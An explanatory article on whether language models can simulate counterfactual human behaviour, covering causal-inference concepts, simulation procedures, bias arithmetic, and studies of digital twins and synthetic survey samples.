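# Can language models simulate how people would have behaved under a different treatment, and how far can the results be trusted?

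## What it means to simulate a counterfactual

A simulated counterfactual is an estimate, made with a language model, of what people would have done under a treatment they did not receive. Social scientists, market researchers and AI developers produce such estimates because a model can answer thousands of questions in minutes, for much less money than it takes to recruit people.

Suppose a clinic texts some of its patients the day before an appointment, and 80 percent of those patients turn up. The attendance records can't show how many of them would have turned up without the text, because they contain only what happened. A researcher could instead describe each of these patients to a language model, leave out the reminder, ask whether the person keeps the appointment, and count the answers. This is easy to do, but working out what the count estimates and how it might be wrong takes some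 vocabulary, most of which is older than language models.

### Potential outcomes and randomisation

Y(1) is what a given patient does with the reminder, and Y(0) is what the same patient does without it. These are the patient's potential outcomes, and the effect of the reminder on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). In an experiment, patients in the treatment arm get the text, and patients in the control arm get nothing or whatever the clinic normally sends. The choice of control matters because an effect is always relative to some alternative. The effect of a text compared with no message is different from its effect compared with a phone call.

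A patient either gets the text or doesn't, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The other is the counterfactual. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", and more careful measurement can't solve it. A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery, she would have died after one. Her doctors never learn this, so they are missing at least half of what they would need to calculate the surgery's effect on her.

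The statistician's way out is to give up on Joyce and estimate an average. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated population, and the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The right-hand side is useful because its two averages can come from different people, as long as the two groups are comparable. If the clinic texts only patients who have missed appointments before, the reminded group would have had worse attendance anyway, and comparing the two groups will make the reminder look weaker than it is. If the clinic instead chooses randomly who gets a text, the assignment is independent of both potential outcomes, so attendance in the control arm is an unbiased estimate of what attendance would be across the whole population without reminders.

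Say the clinic runs that lottery and finds 80 percent attendance with the text and 70 percent without. The average treatment effect is 10 percentage points. Holland warns that such an average may describe a particular person badly. The clinic would see the same figures if the text brought in 10 patients in every 100 and changed nothing for the rest, or if it brought in 30 and deterred 20 who would otherwise have come.

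### Predicting an intervention and imagining a different past

People use "what if" for two questions that need different evidence. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest, association, covers what we can expect of one variable after seeing another. The second, intervention, is written P(y | do(x)) and is the probability of outcome y if someone sets the treatment to x. The highest, the counterfactual in the strict sense, is written P(y_x | x′, y′). It is the probability that the outcome would have been y under treatment x, given that the person actually received x′ and did y′. Pearl's example is what a man named Joe, who has two years of college and a known salary, would earn if he had finished.

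For the clinic, "How many patients would attend if we stopped sending texts?" is a question about an intervention. "How many of the patients we texted would have attended anyway?" asks how people would have behaved under a treatment they didn't get, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places questions of this form on the counterfactual level. In practice, the clinic can still answer it for the texted group as a whole from the control arm's attendance, because the lottery ensures that the two groups differ only by chance.

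Some of the patients who got the text and came would have come without it, but the trial gives only a range for their share. If the text put nobody off, the 70 in every 100 who attend without it are all among the 80 who attend with it, so the share is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent. If the text brought in 30 and put off 20, only 50 in every 100 would attend either way, so the share is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because we never see both outcomes in one patient.

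To get a single answer, a researcher needs a model of how the outcome comes about. The standard method has three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what the person did to infer unobserved facts about them, such as how forgetful a patient is. Action changes the treatment in the model. Prediction recomputes the outcome for the same person, forgetfulness included. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that without abduction, the procedure only answers a question about an intervention. In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), the last step puts the person's inferred background factors into the equation that generates the outcome, so the analyst needs both. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the answer depends on the equations used.

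Most language-model simulations contain no abduction step. A prompt that describes a 54-year-old woman with a part-time job and asks whether she keeps an appointment yields a prediction about people like her under one condition. A digital twin, a simulated participant built from detailed data about one real person, comes closer to a counterfactual in the strict sense. If the prompt also states that she got a text reminder and came, and asks what she would have done without it, the question has the full counterfactual form, but the answer may not. Nobody has written down the equations, and a language model can produce a plausible sentence about what she would have done without having inferred anything stable about her.

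### Where the method came from

The method took shape in 2022 and 2023. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, thousands of short first-person backstories taken from real respondents to American surveys, and compared its answers with theirs. They called the result a "silicon sample". *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reran classic experiments with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a paper since rewritten for newer models, treated the model as an economic agent that researchers can give preferences and information and then observe. They call it *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory, and regard such experiments as closer to theory than to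 data, with results that still need to be confirmed with people. The idea has since spread widely. Recht (2026), a sceptic, writes in *Frontiers in Making up People* of several sought-after startups and hundreds of research papers. Survey researchers remain unconvinced. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

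### A simulation, step by step

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure as common practice. Applied to the clinic, it works as follows.

1. Choose the population. The clinic wants its own patients, who may be older and sicker than the average adult. A model left to itself reflects whoever wrote its training text, so the researcher has to supply the right mix of people. Argyle and colleagues did this by drawing their backstories from a national survey.
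2. Write the personas. A persona is the description of a person that the model receives before it answers as that person. Most are short. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the typical prompt contains the participant's demographics, the question with its answer choices, and an instruction about output format.
3. Add the treatment text. For the treatment arm, the prompt includes the reminder as the patient would read it. For the control arm, it doesn't. Everything else stays the same.
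4. Elicit an outcome. The researcher asks whether the person attends and records a yes or a no, or else reads off the probability that the model assigns to each answer.
5. Average the outcomes within each arm.
6. Subtract the control average from the treatment average. The result is the simulated average treatment effect.

The fourth step involves more choices than it seems to. Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford, and her colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice answers do not look much like the distribution of human answers (reported in Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). Asking the model to simulate 30 people at once, or to describe the likely distribution in words, came closer.

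In a well-known survey question from 1986, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. About 82 percent of respondents judged this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and new prices of $16, $20, $40 and $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. The price is the treatment, so the effect of charging $100 rather than $20 is the difference between the average fairness ratings at those two prices. GPT-4 generally rated bigger increases as less fair, and its ratings were harsher with the left-wing personas than with the right-wing ones.

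In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical, which would hardly ever happen with 100 people. Running the same prompt more times reduces the random noise in the simulated average but adds no new people, so 2,400 simulated answers deserve less confidence than answers from 2,400 respondents. More runs also don't reduce the most important error, which is the gap between the model and the population.

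Simulation has an advantage over human experiments because the researcher can show the same persona the reminder, start afresh, and ask again without it. This reveals both potential outcomes, and the two arms match exactly on everything the persona states, without random assignment. But the outcomes belong to a simulated participant, and the researcher still can't observe both for the real patient, which is the fundamental problem of causal inference. The arms may also differ on traits the persona leaves unstated, because the treatment text itself can shift them (a problem known as user drift).

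### Asking for the effect directly

A researcher can also skip the personas, describe the experiment to the model, and ask it to predict the result. Chen, Hu and Lu (2024), in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tried both approaches with GPT-4 on 15 published field experiments from marketing and information systems. In "observer mode" the model read the design and chose among the published conclusion, its reverse, and no relationship. In "participant mode" it played the people in each arm. Observer mode was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and participant mode was right 47.9 percent of the time.

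I would be wrong to leave that as a win for forecasting.

Each participant prompt ran only five times, so one changed answer moves a yes-or-no share by 20 percentage points, and that noise could easily hide a small real effect. The observer scores ranged from 100 percent on three of the experiments to zero on one about popularity information. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78 percent accuracy for direct prediction on a larger set, but accuracy was also weaker on some topics, including ethnicity and social norms.

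Other comparisons have produced mixed results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the effect sizes in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In *Automated social science*, by contrast, a model was good at guessing the signs of effects in simulated social interactions but could not reliably guess their sizes. In the paper's auction, the simulation closely matched the predictions of economic theory, but the prices the model gave when asked directly were inaccurate.

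Neither approach is better in general, and they fail in different ways. A direct forecast draws on what the model has learned about similar experiments, and it gives a conclusion or a number with little to inspect. A simulation also gives an average for each arm. The clinic knows that 80 percent of the patients it texted came, so it can check the simulated treatment arm against that figure before relying on the simulated control arm.

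### Level, effect and trend

A simulation can be right about one feature of behaviour and wrong about another. The level is the average outcome within an arm, and level bias is the gap between the simulated and the real level. The effect is the difference in level between arms. The trend is how the level changes over time.

In the clinic's trial the real levels were 80 and 70 percent. Suppose a simulation produces 98 and 88. Both levels are 18 points too high, but the effect of 10 points is right because the same error in both arms cancels. Suppose another simulation produces 76 and 74. Most people would call it more realistic because its levels are only 4 points off, but its effect is only 2 points, and the clinic would conclude from it that reminders hardly work.

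Argyle and colleagues' results for the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote show how a trend can be wrong even when the levels look reasonable.

| Election | Simulated | Survey respondents | Level bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 |

Argyle and colleagues describe the bias as mild, which is defensible for the level of Republican support, but the simulation got the direction of change wrong. Between 2016 and 2020, the simulated Republican share among these voters rose by 4 points while the real share fell by 6.5. The error may be partly because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, and partly because the 2020 personas lacked state of residence and feelings about the flag, which the earlier ones included.

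### Measuring the match

Studies that test simulations against real experiments usually cover many treatments and summarise the match in several ways. The effect error for one treatment is the simulated effect minus the real effect. Mean absolute error is the average size of these errors, regardless of direction. Researchers also compute it for individual answers and for levels, so a figure of "2 points" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to. Correlation measures how closely the simulated effects follow the real ones along a straight line, with 1 as a perfect score. Agreement in sign is the share of treatments for which the simulation gets the direction of the effect right.

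These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the clinic tests three versions of its reminder, which raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a simulation predicts increases of 2, 4 and 6 points. The table compares this result with other possible ones.

| Simulated effects (real: 1, 2, 3) | Correlation | Correct signs | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 points |
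| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 points |
| 2, 2, 2 | undefined | 3 of 3 | 0.67 points |
| 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 0 of 3 | 2 points |

The simulation in the first row has a perfect correlation and gets every sign right, but it doubles every effect. Its mean absolute error is no better than that of the last row, which assumes that no reminder works. Correlation doesn't reveal the problem because it stays the same when all the estimates are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. In the second row, the correlation is still perfect even though one reminder appears to do harm. The third row has by far the smallest error but is no help in choosing between the reminders.

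The right measure depends on the decision. If the clinic only wants to pick the best of the three texts, the simulation is good enough, because it ranks them correctly even though it doubles their effects. The doubling matters if the clinic is deciding whether the best text is worth paying for. Per 1,000 patients, that text brings in 30 extra people and the simulation predicts 60, so a clinic that needs 40 to cover its costs would buy a service that loses money.

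Real simulations show this pattern. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* describes a test on 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, in which GPT-4 simulated the responses in each condition. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the measured ones but were systematically too large. Some of the mismatch in any such test arises because a measured effect is an estimate from a limited sample, so even a perfect simulation would miss it by a little. But this sampling noise raises measured effects about as often as it lowers them, so it can't by itself explain why the simulated effects are consistently too large.

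## How errors enter when one arm or both are simulated

Equal errors in the two arms would have cancelled, so GPT-4's errors must have differed between arms when it exaggerated the effects in the 70 survey experiments. Some researchers compare simulated people with real ones, and the real arm may then have no matching error to cancel the model's.

### The arithmetic

Write b₁ for the level bias in the treatment arm and b₀ for the level bias in the control arm. Each simulated average is the real average plus its bias:

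simulated treatment average = E[Y(1)] + b₁

simulated control average = E[Y(0)] + b₀

If both arms are simulated, subtracting the second line from the first gives

estimate = average treatment effect + b₁ − b₀

Only the difference between the biases matters here, so any part that the two arms share drops out. If only the control arm is simulated and the treated people are real, the estimate is

E[Y(1)] − (E[Y(0)] + b₀) = average treatment effect − b₀

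and the whole level bias of the control arm goes into it.

Suppose 60 percent of patients at a second clinic attend with a reminder and 50 percent attend without one. A simulation estimates 70 and 58 percent, so b₁ is 10 points and b₀ is 8.

| Treatment arm | Control arm | Estimated effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 60% | Real, 50% | 10 points | 0 |
| Simulated, 70% | Simulated, 58% | 12 points | +2 |
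| Real, 60% | Simulated, 58% | 2 points | −8 |
| Simulated, 70% | Real, 50% | 20 points | +10 |

Replacing the simulated treatment arm with real patients quadruples the error in the estimate. The last row shows the situation of a clinic that has never sent reminders and wants to know what effect they would have. It has real data only for the control arm, and its estimate is twice the true effect.

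Simulating both arms isn't always better. Suppose a model predicts ordinary attendance well but greatly overestimates the effect of reminders, giving attendance of 72 percent with reminders and 51 percent without. Simulating both arms gives an effect of 21 points, while comparing the real treated patients with the simulated control arm gives 9. The control-only estimate is more accurate whenever b₀ is smaller in size than the gap between b₁ and b₀.

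A clinic with real treated patients can measure b₁. In the original example, its simulated treatment arm is 10 points too high, so it might subtract 10 points from the simulated control arm as well. That leaves 48 percent for the control arm and an effect of 12 points, the same effect it gets by simulating both arms. The two procedures are algebraically the same, and both assume that b₁ equals b₀. To measure b₀, the clinic needs outcomes from untreated people, such as its own patients before it started texting.

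### When the biases cancel

Hullman and colleagues describe a model by Perkowski (2025) in which a digital twin's simulated outcome is the person's real outcome plus three errors: a bias specific to that person, a bias specific to the arm, and random noise. If the language model simulates a patient as more conscientious than she is, and does so equally with and without the reminder, the bias specific to her cancels out when the arms are compared. The bias specific to the arm cancels out only if it is equal in both arms, which Perkowski calls the "Treatment-Invariant Simulation Assumption". Using the same personas in both arms doesn't guarantee this, and *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that user drift is one reason.

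Perkowski also considers a version in which the two biases multiply. Suppose the model overstates each patient's attendance by 8 points on average, and the reminder text increases that overstatement by a quarter. The bias is then 8 points in the control arm and 10 in the treatment arm, as at the second clinic. The estimated effect is still 2 points too high, even though the model makes the same kind of mistake about the same patients in both arms.

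Overestimating both arms can also shrink the estimated effect, because percentages cannot exceed 100. If real attendance is 95 percent with a reminder and 85 percent without, a model that tends to overestimate by 10 points would produce estimates of 100 and 95 percent, which halves the effect. Smith found an extreme case in synthetic samples, where nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer. Two arms that are both close to 100 percent can hardly differ.

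High accuracy on individual answers doesn't rule out a large error in the effect. Suppose a simulation of the second clinic gets 90 percent of patients right in each arm. If all its mistakes in the treatment arm are no-shows it predicted would come, and all its mistakes in the control arm are patients who came but were predicted not to, the simulated levels are 70 and 40 percent instead of 60 and 50. The simulated effect is then 30 points instead of 10, even though the errors average zero across the two arms. This is the worst case, but less extreme patterns of error can also bias estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels with 90 percent accuracy biased a regression estimate by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

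### Why more simulated participants don't help

A confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of answers. Its width shrinks with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many answers make it a tenth as wide. More answers don't reduce level bias, because they all come from the same model with the same tendency to overstate attendance.

The table gives 95 percent intervals for the second clinic, where the true effect is 10 points. The intervals assume independent answers and simulated averages of exactly 70 and 58 percent. The last column compares the simulated control arm with 1,000 real patients who got the text.

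| Simulated answers per simulated arm | Both arms simulated | Only the control arm simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.2 to 25.2 | −8.1 to 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 to 16.2 | −2.3 to 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.7 to 13.3 | −1.2 to 5.2 |

With 100 answers, both intervals contain the true effect, mainly because they are so wide, but with 10,000 neither does. The large simulation would therefore lead a researcher who reads the bottom row in the usual way to rule out the true effect with some confidence.

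A randomised trial with real patients has no such bias, but it does have random error, which is typically 2 points here with 1,225 patients per arm. Simulating both arms with an unlimited number of answers is about as accurate. The control-only estimate is 8 points off, which is about the typical error of a trial with 77 patients per arm. The clinic can't calculate these equivalent trial sizes beforehand because it would need to know the biases.

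Collecting more simulated answers does remove one kind of bias. Some researchers use a regression to predict human outcomes from simulated ones, then estimate the effect from the predictions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) proves, for a linear version of this method, that random noise in the simulated answers shrinks the estimated effect. Averaging several answers for each person reduces the noise and, with enough answers, eliminates the shrinkage. Averaging would not remove the 8-point error at the clinic, because that error is not random.

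### Repeating a simulated survey

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr examined how much it should reassure a company when a simulated survey gives matching results on a second run. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises their discussion paper. They repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, generating 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruiting three human samples through Prolific for comparison. The study has 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

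The researchers generated synthetic respondents in three ways. Asking for a whole batch in a single prompt gave an average consistency pass rate of 0.59 across the waves. Generating respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first creates varied personas and then expands them into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples. Demographics and broad preferences repeated well, but product perceptions and relationships between variables were much less stable.

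Average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better generation methods improved it far less than they improved consistency. We would expect this from the arithmetic, because rerunning the same model reveals random variation but repeats the bias. The survey had no treatment, however, so we can't tell from it whether errors of this size would cancel between two arms.

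### A loan at another interest rate

A lender knows how a loan turned out at the interest rate it charged, and wants to know how the same loan would have turned out at a different rate. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, put this question to GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, using data on about 800,000 three-year personal loans made through the online platform LendingClub between 2014 and 2017. The alternative rates came from earlier research on fairer pricing. They were 0.2 percentage points lower on average, but individual rates differed from the originals by much more, in both directions.

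Yang prompted GPT-3.5 to produce a discussion among four credit-risk experts. The prompt included the loan's details, the borrower's credit profile, the platform's average figures and the actual outcome. In one case, the borrower had fully repaid a loan at 14.99 percent interest in 36 months, and GPT-3.5 had to predict the outcome at 13.08 percent. The prompt also included a statistical model's forecast that this borrower would finish repaying in 8 months. GPT-3.5 predicted 22 months. Yang then used the predicted outcome and month to reconstruct the payments and calculate the return on investment.

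| | Average rate | Average return | Loans charged off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes, original rates | 11.8% | 4.36% | 12.34% |
| Statistical model, alternative rates | 11.6% | 4.34% | 6.22% |
| GPT-3.5, alternative rates | 11.6% | 3.68% | 9.65% |

A lender charges off a loan when it gives up on collecting it. The table's first row is real and the others are simulated, so differences between them include all of the level bias at the alternative rates. Read as effects, these differences suggest that the new rates would cut charge-offs by 2.7 points according to GPT-3.5 and by 6.1 according to the statistical model. Yang finds GPT-3.5's charge-off rate more believable because it is closer to the real 12.34 percent. That is weak support, because the prompt contained the real outcome of every loan, and a model that simply repeated those outcomes would have produced exactly 12.34 percent.

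Nobody can check the counterfactual returns directly, so Yang validated the method in two other ways. One was to have GPT-3.5 predict the real outcomes of 10,000 loans at their original rates, this time without telling it what had happened. Its predictions explained 1.97 percent of the variation in returns (R²) with a simple prompt and 2.84 percent with the best prompt, which included a machine-learning forecast. A conventional machine-learning model explained 3.48 percent. Yang also tested whether GPT-3.5 was merely repeating the forecast in its prompt, and found that it added something, since the best combination of the two predictions gave GPT-3.5's a weight of about 5 percent.

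These R² figures don't measure level bias. The raw predictions had a strongly negative R², so Yang fitted a line from predicted to actual returns and scored the corrected predictions, and did the same for the machine-learning model. The correction removes any constant error, but it requires real returns, which exist only at the original rates. Errors in level could be large, as the charge-off predictions show. GPT-3.5 predicted that 1.7 percent of loans would be charged off when prompted to answer as the borrower, and 36.1 percent when prompted for an expert's view with the same facts about the loan. The real rate was 12.3 percent, and R² was 1.97 percent for both prompts. The four-expert prompt that had the best R² produced a predicted charge-off rate of 36.3 percent.

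On the one task where Yang could measure it, the level bias ranged from about −11 to +24 points, while the apparent effect was −2.7 points. The bias may well have been smaller with the counterfactual prompt, because the real outcome anchored the model's answers. But this difference also means that Yang tested the model on one task and used it for another. Testing the counterfactual prompt at the original rate would not measure the bias either, since the model could copy the real outcome.

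The other validation checked logical consistency. A loan that was charged off should still fail if its interest rate had been higher, and a loan that was repaid should still be repaid if its rate had been lower. GPT-3.5's answers followed the first rule 85.3 percent of the time and the second 99.6 percent. GPT-4o always followed both on a sample of 10,000 loans. Again, a model that always repeats the original outcome would pass every time. The rules also don't cover the cases that determine the size of the effect, which are failed loans at lower rates and repaid loans at higher ones. GPT-3.5's violations may also matter. If half of the failed loans were given a higher rate, the ones it wrongly predicted would be repaid would account for about 0.9 of the 2.7 points.

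A model can estimate an average effect correctly without a high R² on observed outcomes. For example, a model that predicted the true overall average return for every borrower would have an R² of zero but no level bias. Yang's description of accuracy on observed outcomes as necessary, but not sufficient, for a good counterfactual model is therefore too strong for average effects if accuracy means R².

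Predicting loan defaults accurately doesn't show that a model can simulate the effect of a different interest rate, because lenders don't set rates at random. They charge risky borrowers more, so a high rate is a sign of risk as well as something that makes the loan harder to repay. A model can predict defaults well by treating the rate as a sign of risk, and then wrongly predict that a lower rate would make the same borrower much safer. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, that observational data can't certify that a simulation accurately predicts the effects of an intervention without strong assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured differences between the people who got different treatments.

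Such data can still show that a simulation is wrong. Suppose half of a group of borrowers paid a high interest rate and 10 percent of them defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other half would have defaulted at that rate, but the share must lie between 0 and 100 percent. If everyone had paid the high rate, between 5 and 55 percent of the whole group would have defaulted, so a simulated default rate of 60 percent is wrong. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* develops tests from bounds of this kind for treatments that unfold over time. The bounds are wide, and a simulation within them may still be far off. To find out whether GPT-3.5's 2.7 points are right, a lender would have to assign interest rates at random to some new loans and wait three years.

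## How well simulated people represent individuals and groups

The second clinic's level biases were averages over all its patients. A model that overestimates by 8 points on average may overestimate by 20 points for pensioners and underestimate by 4 points for students. Some of these errors seriously distort an estimated effect, while others don't change it. The size of the errors depends partly on what the researcher tells the model about each person.

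### From a few facts to a digital twin

The simplest persona lists a few demographic facts, such as age, sex, education and political party. It describes a type of person, so the model's answer is a prediction for anyone who fits that description. To make a digital twin, which simulates one real person, the researcher usually puts that person's earlier answers in the prompt before the new question.

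Twin-2K-500, a public set of digital twins, comes from 2,058 Americans who spent an average of 145 minutes answering 500 questions over four survey waves. Only 14 of the questions are demographic. Another 279 come from personality tests, 85 measure cognitive ability, 34 measure economic preferences, 48 come from experiments on biases in judgement, and 40 belong to a pricing study. Written out, each persona is about 128,000 characters long.

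Interviews are another source of detail. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a project by J. S. Park and colleagues in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The transcripts were then used to prompt a simulated "twin" of each person. Park's team tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the real person gave the same answers two weeks later. Personas with only demographic facts scored 0.74, twins with interviews 0.83, and twins with interviews and survey answers 0.86. On economic games, the twins scored only 0.66.

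Many companies have years of miscellaneous customer data, but most have no interviews or purpose-built surveys. To imitate this situation, Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 Germans from the Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. They ranked its questions by how evenly people's answers were spread, because a question that everyone answers alike doesn't help distinguish one person from another, and added them to the personas in steps. They then tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back. More detail improved the twins throughout, but the top three quarters of the ranked questions gave most of the benefit. With the full set, a plain record of past answers gave better accuracy than a written summary of the person. Letting the model reason before answering improved its ranking of people but not its accuracy.

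This only applies to detail that comes from the person. Researchers who are short of real data can have a language model invent hobbies and opinions for a persona, but these details reflect the model's assumptions. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a page from the Columbia University group behind Twin-2K-500, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive simulated outcomes. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, L. Li and colleagues (2025) found that bias grows with the amount of model-written persona text.

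### Nineteen studies of people and their twins

The broadest test of digital twins is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026. It reports 19 studies run on members of the Twin-2K-500 panel and on their twins, which were simulated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The studies involved 1,784 people, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's press release.

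The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, listing them publicly before collecting the data. The outcomes include willingness to share a particular article and likelihood of applying for a particular job. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so GPT-4.1 could not have read their results. Because each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart, the team could compare their answers directly.

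Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, taken as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The average was 0.748, which is less impressive when compared with the scores of other methods. The table converts Peng and colleagues' results, including two that Kinzinger and Hartmann report, to the average error on a 7-point scale.

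| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.5 |
| The same person, asked again | 0.817 | 1.1 |

The last row comes from different questions put to the same panel, so it is only a rough upper limit. Still, nearly all the improvement over random numbers comes from GPT-4.1's general knowledge of how people answer. The published abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, describes the twins as "only modestly more accurate" than the base model. The difference between twins and demographic personas was too small to distinguish from chance.

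The table also shows that dividing by people's own consistency can give even random numbers a high score. On these figures, random numbers would score 77 percent, compared with 92 percent (0.748/0.817) for the twins.

Peng and colleagues also checked, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes but averaged only 0.20, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people. By this measure, the extra detail did help, and the twins beat the demographic personas. Researchers would have had to run the study on about 180 people first to train a conventional machine-learning model that matched the twins.

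More detail about a person can improve correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods miss each answer by 1 point, but the twins get the difference between the two people right. On the real outcome behind this example, correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic personas to 0.555 with twins, while accuracy rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

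A treatment effect is a difference between two conditions for the same people, so estimating it depends more on getting differences right than on predicting exact answers. That makes the low accuracy gain less serious than it looks. However, the correlation only measures differences between people. A twin panel could rank patients perfectly by how reliably they attend appointments and still be wrong about how a reminder would change their attendance.

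The extra detail did not improve the estimated population averages. The average twin answer was 0.352 standard deviations from the average human answer, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about 10 people would be equally accurate. That figure is slightly too high because they square the average error, which understates the average squared error. The equivalent survey would have at most 8 people.

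GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, but the team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the panel's data. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232. The best German twins reached 0.59, but their test questions came from the same household survey as their personas, so the higher score doesn't show that they were better built. Someone's past answers about work and family predict their other answers on those topics much better than they predict their responses in a novel experiment.

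### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues call the twins' most general fault insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too much like each other. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140 of these after correcting for multiple tests. Earlier, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* gave ChatGPT 3.5 personas based on real respondents to a national election survey and found averages close to the real ones but too little variation around them.

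The twins' answers were also closer to those of GPT-4.1 without a persona (an average distance of 17.5 percent of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (25.2 percent). This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because people are inconsistent. When panel members answered the same questions twice, their answers differed by about 18 percent of the scale, so even an excellent twin could hardly be closer than that to a person's single answer.

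The second distortion is stereotyping, or answering as a typical member of a group instead of as an individual. As evidence of this, the twins' answers differed from the demographic personas' answers by only 13.2 percent of the scale. The same inconsistency in people affects this comparison, and two personas that run on the same model and share 14 facts would give similar answers anyway. Still, the small difference shows that about 486 further answers changed the twins' behaviour surprisingly little.

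The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a distortion that Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Some of this may be because educated people write more of the training text. The twins may match moderates better because both tend to avoid extreme answers.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. In a study of creativity, they rated ideas lower when they thought a human had produced them.

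Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. They made no errors on factual questions that people often got wrong. They also showed neither the attraction effect, in which people like an option more after seeing a slightly worse version of it, nor the compromise effect, in which people prefer the middle option.

Hyper-rationality could bias a treatment effect. For example, reminders work because people forget, so a simulated patient who never forgets would not benefit from one. The mega-study also suggests that a model may reproduce a famous effect from memory. The twins showed a strong default effect (a preference for whatever option is already selected) in a classic published experiment, but not in a new one.

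### How groups come out in surveys

Errors about individuals would matter less if they averaged out within each group, but the survey evidence suggests that many don't. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center comparison of synthetic surveys that used digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The synthetic surveys' errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. The surveys also exaggerated differences between groups and produced near-universal answers.

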